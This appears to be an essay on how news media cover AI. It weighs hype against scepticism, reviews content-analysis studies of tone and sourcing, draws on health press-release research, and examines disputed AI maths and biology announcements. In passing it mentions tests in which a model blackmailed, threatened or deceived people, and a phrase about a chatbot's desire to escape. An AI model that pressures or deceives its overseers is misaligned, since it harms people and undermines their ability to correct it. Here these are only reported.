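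Newsletters can strengthen these habits, since writers who attract subscribers with scepticism risk losing them if they change their views. Longreads (2025), introducing a WIRED profile of Ed Zitron, says that he has found "a healthy niche" as a technology pessimist and offers readers hope that the industry will get its comeuppance. He is also a publicist whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI. Because he earns money from the industry and attracts an audience by attacking it, his opinions are hard to predict from his income.

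Sceptics reply that doubt can harm the people who express it. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* maintains that critics are often shut out of the discussion and that some have suffered severe damage to their careers. Marcus says that ridicule from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others has brought him steady hate mail. Scepticism can still benefit some people, since an independent writer may gain subscribers by criticising an AI company, while a researcher who hopes to work there may lose by it. Neither side offers figures, so the incentives explain why dismissing AI might appeal to some writers, but not how much dismissive coverage they produce.

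### When doubt is reasonable

Someone who knows nothing about AI except that the speaker profits from it is right to doubt the speaker's claims. Suppose, for illustration, that this person thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made some breakthrough. Suppose also that the company would announce a real breakthrough 90% of the time, but would make the same announcement 60% of the time without one. The announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to about 27%, because the company would probably have made it even without a breakthrough.

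Now suppose that outside testers examine the model, using a test that a real breakthrough would pass 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that the breakthrough is real rises from 27% to about 87%. A listener who still dismisses the claim because of the company's motive is ignoring the stronger evidence. There is even more reason to look past the motive with the Riemann proof, because Anthropic's financial interest doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof.

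The sceptics' best reply is that companies often withhold the evidence that would settle the matter, and that it is the companies' job to supply it. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that the company had not explained its procedure, the model's design or how often the model failed. He concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI or merely a clever use of proof-checking software. These gaps are no reason to doubt the theorems, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the model's failure rate. But a model that solves one problem in two is much more useful than one that solves one in ten thousand, and readers couldn't tell which kind OpenAI had built.

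A company's warnings should also carry less weight if its earlier ones proved unfounded. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and later published it. Sceptics' predictions should be judged the same way. Newton quotes Marcus predicting that AI would "soon flame out", which has not happened in the two years since.

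Testing a doubtful claim is a better response than calling it marketing. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a striking company claim, and its subtitle refers to the importance of independent evaluation. This approach is less common partly because it takes far more work.

### Is "normalcy" a fair name?

Kapoor worked on that research, so he is an odd fit for a list of people who underrate AI. Morris describes normalcy as the view that AI will not radically disrupt society and that nobody needs to take drastic steps to prepare. She responds that people are bad at judging exponential growth, and that AI companies now use their own models to speed up AI research. She also cites layoffs at software companies and slower hiring of junior programmers.

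These are good reasons to expect rapid technical progress, but they are weaker evidence for rapid adoption outside the software industry. Morris's own discussion of hype supports the view that adoption will be slower. She notes that public distrust, regulation and the need for infrastructure have made driverless taxis spread much more slowly than their makers predicted, even though they have better safety records than human drivers.

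Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and says that calling AI normal is "not to understate" its impact. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their choice of word was partly to blame for the confusion, though it may also have helped the essay spread. The newsletter writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

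Their latest position is harder to mistake for complacency because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces their new research organisation, sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. It says that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics consider only the potential, while defenders of existing institutions consider only the obstacles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to take both seriously.

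In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and an opponent answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the opponent about the delay but go on to ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster without making it less safe. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of AI agents as researchers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

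Morris's label fits only part of their view. They expect slow adoption but fast technical progress, and they are not telling people to relax, since they call for "dramatic institutional change". The word "slow" hides the difference between adoption and technical progress, but VET can record it because it treats technical progress, adoption and social effects as separate speeds. Morris, however, wrote five months before the November essay and was responding to the 2025 one, which she describes as sceptical that AGI or superintelligence was a realistic goal. A news story can take the November view and report that hospitals will need years to make good use of a powerful new model without dismissing the model.

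## Which way news coverage leans when it is measured

A third group, mostly media scholars, thinks much AI coverage is sober and doubts that it leans heavily towards either hype or denial. Where it does lean, they think it follows habits that newsrooms bring to every subject, such as favouring conflict and bad news. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT but also considerable doubt about where the technology was heading, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

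Magalhães still criticizes the journalists. All three newspapers treated the arrival of AI as inevitable, whatever its effects, and he argues that this served the big technology companies. He would have liked them to give more space to people who want to resist AI. If he is right, an article can favor the industry even when its tone is sober.

*AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, also traces hype to the combined effect of several causes. These are the norms of journalism, the algorithms of digital media, the prestige of technical experts and the promises of technology leaders.

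Many arguments about news coverage of AI rest on articles the critic chose. Content analysis is meant to avoid this. Researchers select articles by a fixed rule and have people or language models answer the same questions about each one. When people answer the questions, several of them read some of the same articles, and researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

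Most of these studies measure tone, not accuracy. A report that a model failed a test counts as negative even if it is correct. Alarm about what AI can do and dismissal of it both count as negative, as does Vinsel's criti-hype. A high share of negative articles therefore could not refute the view that gloomy coverage helps sell AI.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most careful test of whether newspapers hype AI. It covers 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, and their agreement (alpha) was generally above 0.80, which researchers usually regard as reliable.

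Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The lead for benefits comes from The Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper that published 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits more than twice as often as costs. Costs were more prominent in 50% of The Washington Post's articles and benefits in 29%. At The New York Times, the figures were 43% for costs and 38% for benefits. If each newspaper had equal weight, the overall split would be nearly even, at about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

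Few articles used the language of hype, which Vicsek and colleagues define as extremely positive or grandiose expectations. Such language usually took up a sentence or two and was connected to someone from the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common. The New York Times, for example, looked back at IBM's Watson, which the company had once promoted with grand visions, as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris". More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared.

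This is good evidence against the claim that the leading American newspapers were full of hype about AI that year. But the three newspapers' output on AI had fallen since 2019, and it surged only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Vicsek and colleagues also left predictions of catastrophe out of their definition of hype. This omission mattered little when such predictions were rare, but the researchers think later coverage contained more of them.

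The same results partly support the view that the press understates AI. Articles that called the systems of 2021 clumsy were probably fair, but nine in ten articles dealt mainly with the present. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that this focus can lead readers to expect little change, but ChatGPT was released five months after the last article in the sample.

### Who gets quoted

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each article quoted an invested source, meaning someone who gains if the product discussed succeeds. They counted company staff and any university researchers who were developing the product.

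| Sources quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

The gap between 71% and 12% is too large to be due to chance, even with groups of only 52 and 41 articles. The margins of error run from about 58% to 82% for the first figure and from about 5% to 26% for the second. Articles that also quoted outsiders fall in between, which is consistent with outsiders making reporters more critical.

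However, the subject of a story affects both whom a reporter calls and the story's tone. A reporter covering a new product will call the company that made it, but one covering police use of face recognition may have no reason to call the developer, and that story would be critical either way.

Differences in story topic could produce percentages of positive stories close to the real ones, even if the choice of sources had no effect on tone. Suppose, as an invented example, that newspapers publish 100 stories about new products, of which 80% are positive, and 100 about controversies, of which 10% are positive. Suppose also that sources don't affect tone. If 60 of the product stories and 10 of the controversy stories quote only invested sources, 49 of those 70 stories (70%) will be positive. If 5 product stories and 50 controversy stories quote no invested source, 9 of those 55 (16%) will be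 positive.

The real comparison is also complicated because the group without invested sources includes articles that quoted nobody. The sample included opinion pieces, such as one in The Washington Post by Timnit Gebru and a co-author that attacked "fever-pitch hype". People who write opinion pieces usually have their view before they start, and often quote no one. A reporter's view can also affect the choice of sources, since a reporter who already likes a product may see no need to call a critic.

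Tone also varied by newspaper. Among articles that quoted only invested sources, 38% of those in The New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. In the critical articles, the journalists raised the objections themselves. Quoting only invested sources therefore doesn't determine a story's tone, at least when the reporter is willing to challenge them.

Vicsek and colleagues write that sources' positions influence the framing, but a count of published articles cannot establish that influence. A better test would compare different outlets' stories about the same announcement, so that only the sources varied and not the subject. The result is still a useful warning for readers, because an article about a new AI system that quotes only the people who built it will probably be favorable, whatever the reason.

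Nielsen reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. He concludes that reporting tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. In a 2018 study of British media by the institute, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic angle.

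The British figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because a count of sources doesn't show whether an article accepts a company's announcement or criticizes it. Most of the research that Nielsen reviews also predates the boom in chatbots.

Company executives still dominate the commentary in newer coverage. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports an analysis of 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 by CARMA, a firm that monitors media coverage for corporate clients. Chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators in these articles, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. Coverage featuring chief executives was the most positive, and coverage featuring journalists as commentators was the most critical.

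Sanchis's report found that the tone of coverage depended heavily on the subject. About 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI concerned layoffs. Of those articles, 52% were negative and 18% positive, the reverse of the usual pattern, even though the executives were as invested in AI as ever.

### Is the gloom peculiar to AI?

Scholars who blame general news habits for gloomy AI coverage need to show that newspapers are gloomy about other things too. Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to do so in *The Many Morals of AI* by comparing 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not about AI. The AI articles were in English, came from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024.

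Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled every article positive, negative or neutral. In North American newspapers, 33% of articles about AI were negative, more than twice the share in any other region, but the comparison articles were negative even more often, at 41%. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of AI articles and 15% to 25% of comparison articles were negative.

The models also summarized the moral of each story in a sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman treated words such as "risk", "safety" and "accountability" as cautionary. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from elsewhere. When they compared articles with the same tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that the general negativity of North American news largely explains its caution about AI.

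The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison articles are not a sample of ordinary news. They all came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and were either articles in which AI was not a central topic or false matches such as "Air India". Choosing them this way does keep the articles in the two groups similar in length and section.

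More seriously, the models were instructed to label how each story portrayed AI, even when the story was barely about AI. They may have labeled those stories by their general mood, in which case the 41% does measure general gloom. Human readers checked the moral keywords and the sorting of articles by topic, but not the tone labels, so it is hard to be sure what the figure represents.

The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points is also hard to interpret because tone and moral partly measure the same thing: a story that portrays AI badly will nearly always have a cautionary moral. Comparing only articles with the same tone would therefore shrink the gap whether North American reporters were gloomy about everything or worried about AI in particular. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causation.

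A regional gap also does not show which region's coverage is skewed. The more positive outlets include China Daily, which is state-run, and newspapers in the Gulf, where governments have invested heavily in AI. Their positive tone may need as much explanation as the negative tone of The New York Times. Another study, by Bárbara Mota, examined 6,829 articles published in twelve newspapers between 2010 and 2024 and also found that coverage differs between richer and poorer parts of the world (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026).

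Evidence from outside technology suggests that news coverage tends to be negative. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds media coverage of the 2024 presidential race favored political spectacle*, describes research on five major American newspapers whose election coverage was largely negative, apart from a brief improvement for Kamala Harris. Articles that mentioned candidates of both parties were persistently negative. Dolan notes that the newspapers mostly leaned to the center or center-left. Elections are also contests by design, so coverage of them is a poor guide to how the same newspapers would treat a new technology.

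General habits can also make coverage too friendly. According to a summary of the special issue introduced by Dodds and colleagues, only about 11% of coverage of the metaverse, the virtual world that Facebook's owner promoted before the AI boom, was critical, and journalists turned from government officials to technology executives for comment when stories about automation became stories about "AI". The same newspapers may well be too hard on politicians and too soft on product launches, and they now cover AI as both political and product news. In Piper and Pearman's North American sample, articles about AI in politics, law and the media leaned negative, while those about health care, computer chips and finance were generally more positive.

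### Words that give software a mind

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) measures how often journalists use the humanizing language that Weiss-Blatt and Bender dislike. Nguyen and Wischnewski started with 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East from 2022 to 2024, and selected the 1,631 centered on large language models. They then hand-coded the 2,188 sentences in those articles that had a model as the grammatical subject.

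About 45% of the articles on language models described the technology as acting on its own. Only 8.8% went further and described it as having mental abilities, such as thinking or understanding. None of the sentences attributed feelings to a model. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental language more than other outlets, but its use did not differ significantly between regions.

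Such language is therefore less common than its critics imply, and it doesn't always flatter the product. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that reporters used it as shorthand or to repeat company claims, and sometimes to attack chatbots, for example by calling them "bullshitters". But only about 6% of the sentences denied that a model could act or think, so reporters seldom corrected the impression.

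The method counts only sentences whose subject is a language model, so it would miss a phrase such as "the chatbot's desire to escape" in a sentence with another subject. ChatGPT also appears in 82.5% of the articles on language models, compared with 2.5% for Claude. Few of these articles are likely to have covered tests in which a model appeared to threaten or deceive people, where mental language most changes a reader's understanding. A count in 2026 might give quite different results.

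### Which dangers the press covers

Some critics think talk of extinction crowds out present harms. That claim is about topics, so it is easier to test than a claim about tone. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 31,252 online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI, which it found in 12,385 of the articles, and to sort those effects into seven categories.

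Present harms received ample attention, at least until late 2024. Of the American articles that reported harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31% covered deliberate misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20% covered failures and dangers of the systems themselves. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, likewise found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy.

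The 20% counted as safety stories includes opposite messages about AI's abilities. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might wipe out humanity. Readers of the first might conclude that AI is feeble, and readers of the second that it is nearly all-powerful. Coverage can therefore look balanced on average across the press even if few readers see a balanced mix.

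Political leaning also affected other topics. Misuse appeared in 43% of the right-leaning outlets' articles, and some of that coverage concerned the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda". The sample misses much of the best-resourced journalism because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and paywalls or sign-up walls blocked many of the others.

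### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The larger samples described so far end in 2024, so they include no coverage of the blackmail test in Claude Opus 4's system card, the attack on Hugging Face or the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Newer counts exist but are rougher.

In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded 498 Danish articles by hand, judging tone from the headline and subheading. The preprint *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* also relies on headlines. CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 500 outlets, and Sanchis's report on the first half of 2026 continues the series.

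| Study | Sample | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 Danish articles | 2025 | 47% | 21% |
| CARMA | 12,000 articles, 37 markets | 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, 45 markets | January to June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

Positive coverage outweighs negative in every row, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the press is simply against AI. The preprint reports an "optimistic bias" in its abstract, but more than three-quarters of the headlines were neutral, and a positive headline about a successful product isn't biased. The Danish study covered only AI in companies, where good news is most likely. Stories about firms that made little or no use of AI were rare and often negative. Vestergaard and colleagues, who are journalists,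 recommend testing companies' promises in practice.

CARMA's figures for 2025 are the most relevant to frontier models. They show that positive coverage jumped around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements, then declined. This fits the argument that reporters depend on companies most at a launch, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies have something new to show at a launch.

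The negative share more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, but some of that change may come from how the coverage was sampled and coded. The second sample covered more countries. The two middle categories, "factual" and "balanced", also shifted a great deal between the reports, which could mean that the coders applied the labels differently. The study parameters in Sanchis's report give the numbers of outlets, markets and articles, but not how CARMA judged tone. CARMA writes these reports for public relations staff, who may need only a rough count to see how the media portray their employers.

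CARMA also says that the media overstate anxiety about AI in more than half of the countries it studied, based on a comparison with a survey of how people feel. If newspaper coverage expresses more worry than readers feel, the coverage may be exaggerated, or readers may not yet know about the developments it describes.

The latest figures show a further shift towards alarm. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%, in CARMA's sample of 3,481 articles from the third quarter of 2026. That quarter included the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A newspaper that reported all three accurately would have printed more frightening stories than in the spring, even if its reporting habits had not changed.

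## How company announcements become news

Articles that quote only a product's makers are mostly favorable, and positive coverage rises around launches, but neither fact shows who exaggerates. A reporter may inflate a careful announcement or accurately repeat an inflated one. The best evidence comes from health science, where researchers can compare a paper with its press release and the resulting news coverage.

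### Press releases in health science

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers they were based on and 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and findings in animals or cells presented as applying to people. They counted anything stronger than the paper's wording as exaggeration, whether or not the paper was right.

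| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Correlation as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

For causal claims, 81% of stories exaggerated after an exaggerated release, compared with 18% after a careful one, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely. The odds, meaning the chance that a story exaggerated divided by the chance that it didn't, were about 20 times as high (81 to 19, or about 4.3, compared with 18 to 82, or about 0.2).

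These figures imply that about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims, and about 85% of those that overstated what animal research showed, followed exaggerated releases. Newsrooms also added some exaggeration, as nearly one in five stories overstated a cause even when the release had not. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually approve the releases, and on competition between universities.

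In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims and animal research held up, but the link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in the news disappeared. They suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault, because it would have included a journalist's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate.

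Both studies found correlations, which can't prove that releases cause exaggerated stories. Press officers and journalists might independently make the same mistake about a surprising paper. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 312 releases from nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). For a random selection of releases, they suggested changing the wording to match the strength of the evidence, adding a statement of whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. The press offices could refuse the changes.

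The suggestions made little difference. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to improve the press release's wording and in 52% when they had not. The effects on the stories' main claims and caveats were too small to distinguish from chance. But the test was weak, because many press offices had already become more careful and the releases in the different groups ended up similar.

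Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-worded release and 32% after a poorly worded one. The gap is large, but it is another correlation, because the releases were no longer grouped by random assignment.

The trial's results on qualifiers are the most relevant to AI coverage. When a release said whether the study could show cause and effect, 20% of the stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release left this out.

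There is little sign that careful wording reduces news coverage, though press officers may fear that it does. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Adams and colleagues found that releases with caveats got more coverage, though press officers may have been more careful with their strongest stories. However, a Dutch study described by Bratton and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked up.

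Press offices can also change how they write. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of relevant releases overstating causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner's paper attracted wide publicity. The fall may have had other causes, and the corresponding drop in news stories was not statistically significant.

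### How far the findings apply to AI

The percentages don't apply to AI companies. University releases describe peer-reviewed papers, whereas an AI company often writes both the technical document and the announcement. Comparing the announcement with the document would miss any exaggeration they share. This matters because researchers themselves play a central part in creating AI hype, as *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues.

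OpenAI's incentives also differ from those of a university press office. The company hardly needs to exaggerate to get a major launch into the news, but it has to impress investors and customers, which a university press office mostly does not.

The way claims pass from announcements into news is more likely to carry over from health to AI, because reporters in a hurry borrow an announcement's wording whether it comes from a university or a company. If AI reporters omit qualifiers as often as health reporters do, few readers will probably see one that a company puts on page 90 of a system card but leaves out of the announcement.

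### What reporters can check on the day

An embargo can make a story more accurate. Scientific journals often send reporters a paper several days early, which gives them time to read it and call experts who had no part in the work. An embargoed company briefing has the same benefit only if the company shares its evidence and lets reporters show it to outsiders. Otherwise, the embargo mainly leads many outlets to publish the company's account at the same moment. Reporters with exclusive access also face pressure to keep it, because if they lose it they will publish after everyone else.

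Companies sometimes arrange the outside checking themselves. Before OpenAI announced a major geometry result in May 2026, it gave several mathematicians early access and later published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Reporters could then quote experts on the day of the announcement, but OpenAI had chosen those experts. Their reactions were not all flattering. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that several thought a proof in the other direction would have been mathematically richer.

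Few newsrooms could have checked the proof. It was 18 pages long, but when others later translated it into Lean for computer checking, it ran to 1.2 million lines. Most outlets don't have a specialist to call on for such stories. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes reporters who are short of time and rely on publicity material, and finds few expert writers on AI. Porto told Straight Arrow that audiences get "more of what's new and less of what's nuanced" because news organizations under financial pressure struggle to pay for deeper reporting.

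### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, some minor and others central to their fields. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. A problem is marked "open" there if Bloom knows of no solution, though someone may already have solved it.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how, in October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's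 rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post.

OpenAI's own staff dropped the important qualifier, "listed as", before any reporter was involved. Sumner and colleagues found the same pattern in universities, but in this case there was no press office in between. Unlike most company claims, this one was easy to check, because it concerned a public list whose owner was online, and it was discredited within days.

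The news stories that followed mostly got the correction right. In *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was a better search engine but not the next Carl Friedrich Gauss, which was fair at the time. The Decoder wrote that the fuss had overshadowed the real story, which was that the model was good at finding relevant papers scattered across the literature.

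Some commentary overcorrected. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier" and wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had found references to other people's papers, and Weil presented the solutions as new. Olson blamed the model for an executive's mistake, and a misleading post is poor evidence about how fast the technology is improving.

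Less than three months later, AI did solve an open Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, fed problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to Problem 333, but learned within hours that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4, 2026, they had solved Problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and a second AI tool confirmed the logic.

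Another success soon followed, on Problem 281. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Tao also warned that successes go viral while failures rarely get published. The success rate in a database of attempts was 1% to 2%. Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mainly by finding old solutions through literature searches.

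The geometry result in May was far more important. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing better arrangements. The announcement came with the proof and a companion paper by outside mathematicians, including Bloom. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

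OpenAI had evidently learned from its earlier mistake, but some reporters were still guarding against it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* mentioned the outside validation in its subheading, yet said the result could be a turning point "if verified over time", even though the mathematicians had already checked the proof. The October episode gave reporters good reason to ask for outside confirmation, but not to keep doubting a result once they had it.

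OpenAI's announcement reported how often its models solved this one problem, but not how the new model did on the other Erdős problems in the same evaluation. In September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems that Bloom considered important and difficult. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a budget of $300 per problem, and the other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra brought the total to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. A news story could accurately report that one of those solutions cost a few hundred dollars and still leave out most of what Epoch spent. More capable models have since proved much harder results, so these rates only describe what AI could do at the start of September.

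### Correct proofs and disputed credit

By the summer of 2026, mathematicians were arguing more about whose ideas AI's proofs contained than about whether the proofs were right. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported in Scientific American that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas from other mathematicians (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). OpenAI later changed its sentence about the lack of progress.

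Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but that the company's "big PR machine" "does not care about being 100 percent accurate". If he is right, the press release added the exaggeration, as press releases often did in the health studies. But the paper was nearly 250 pages long and experts took several days to find the problems, so a reporter writing on the first day had little chance of finding them.

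Howlett's headline also simplified the dispute by using "experts say" for critics whose views differ. The article quotes Steven Miller, whose 2016 argument appears in one of the proofs, as saying that OpenAI's conduct "points to research misconduct". Fournier-Facio's criticism is milder because he thinks OpenAI's mathematicians meant well.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The model proved that solutions to the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time in three dimensions. According to InternetUA, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published a statement two days earlier suggesting that others' work had been used without proper credit. Reporters therefore had a critic to quote on the day of the announcement. Axios' headline, *OpenAI's historic math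 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), included both the result and the dispute.

A month later, The Week published *Proof* (2026) under the headline "Did AI really crack a math 'Holy Grail'?" The article is about a dispute over credit. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the problem for months with the help of another OpenAI model, said that the company's proof "ripped off their unpublished work". OpenAI denied this. If they are right, OpenAI behaved badly, but the proof is no less correct. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that the proof had failed.

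Credit matters when judging a model's ability from a proof, because completing someone else's nearly finished argument is less impressive than starting from nothing. A careful story would treat correctness and originality as separate questions and quote people who can judge each. In a joint statement, hundreds of mathematicians similarly urged policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases and popular articles.

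OpenAI has been slow to act on similar advice. In August it asked about 40 mathematicians how to handle such results, and they advised against releasing them only through a blog or a tweet. *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the company then announced hundreds more discoveries without papers explaining them. The timing of some announcements also suits the company. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* notes that OpenAI timed the announcement of one proof to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

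### Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

Biological claims are harder to settle because no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists turned it into a tool for editing genes. The CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses.

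"CRISPR-like" refers to a resemblance, but many readers know CRISPR only as a way to edit genes and may assume the new system can do the same. In early October, nobody yet knew what it did.

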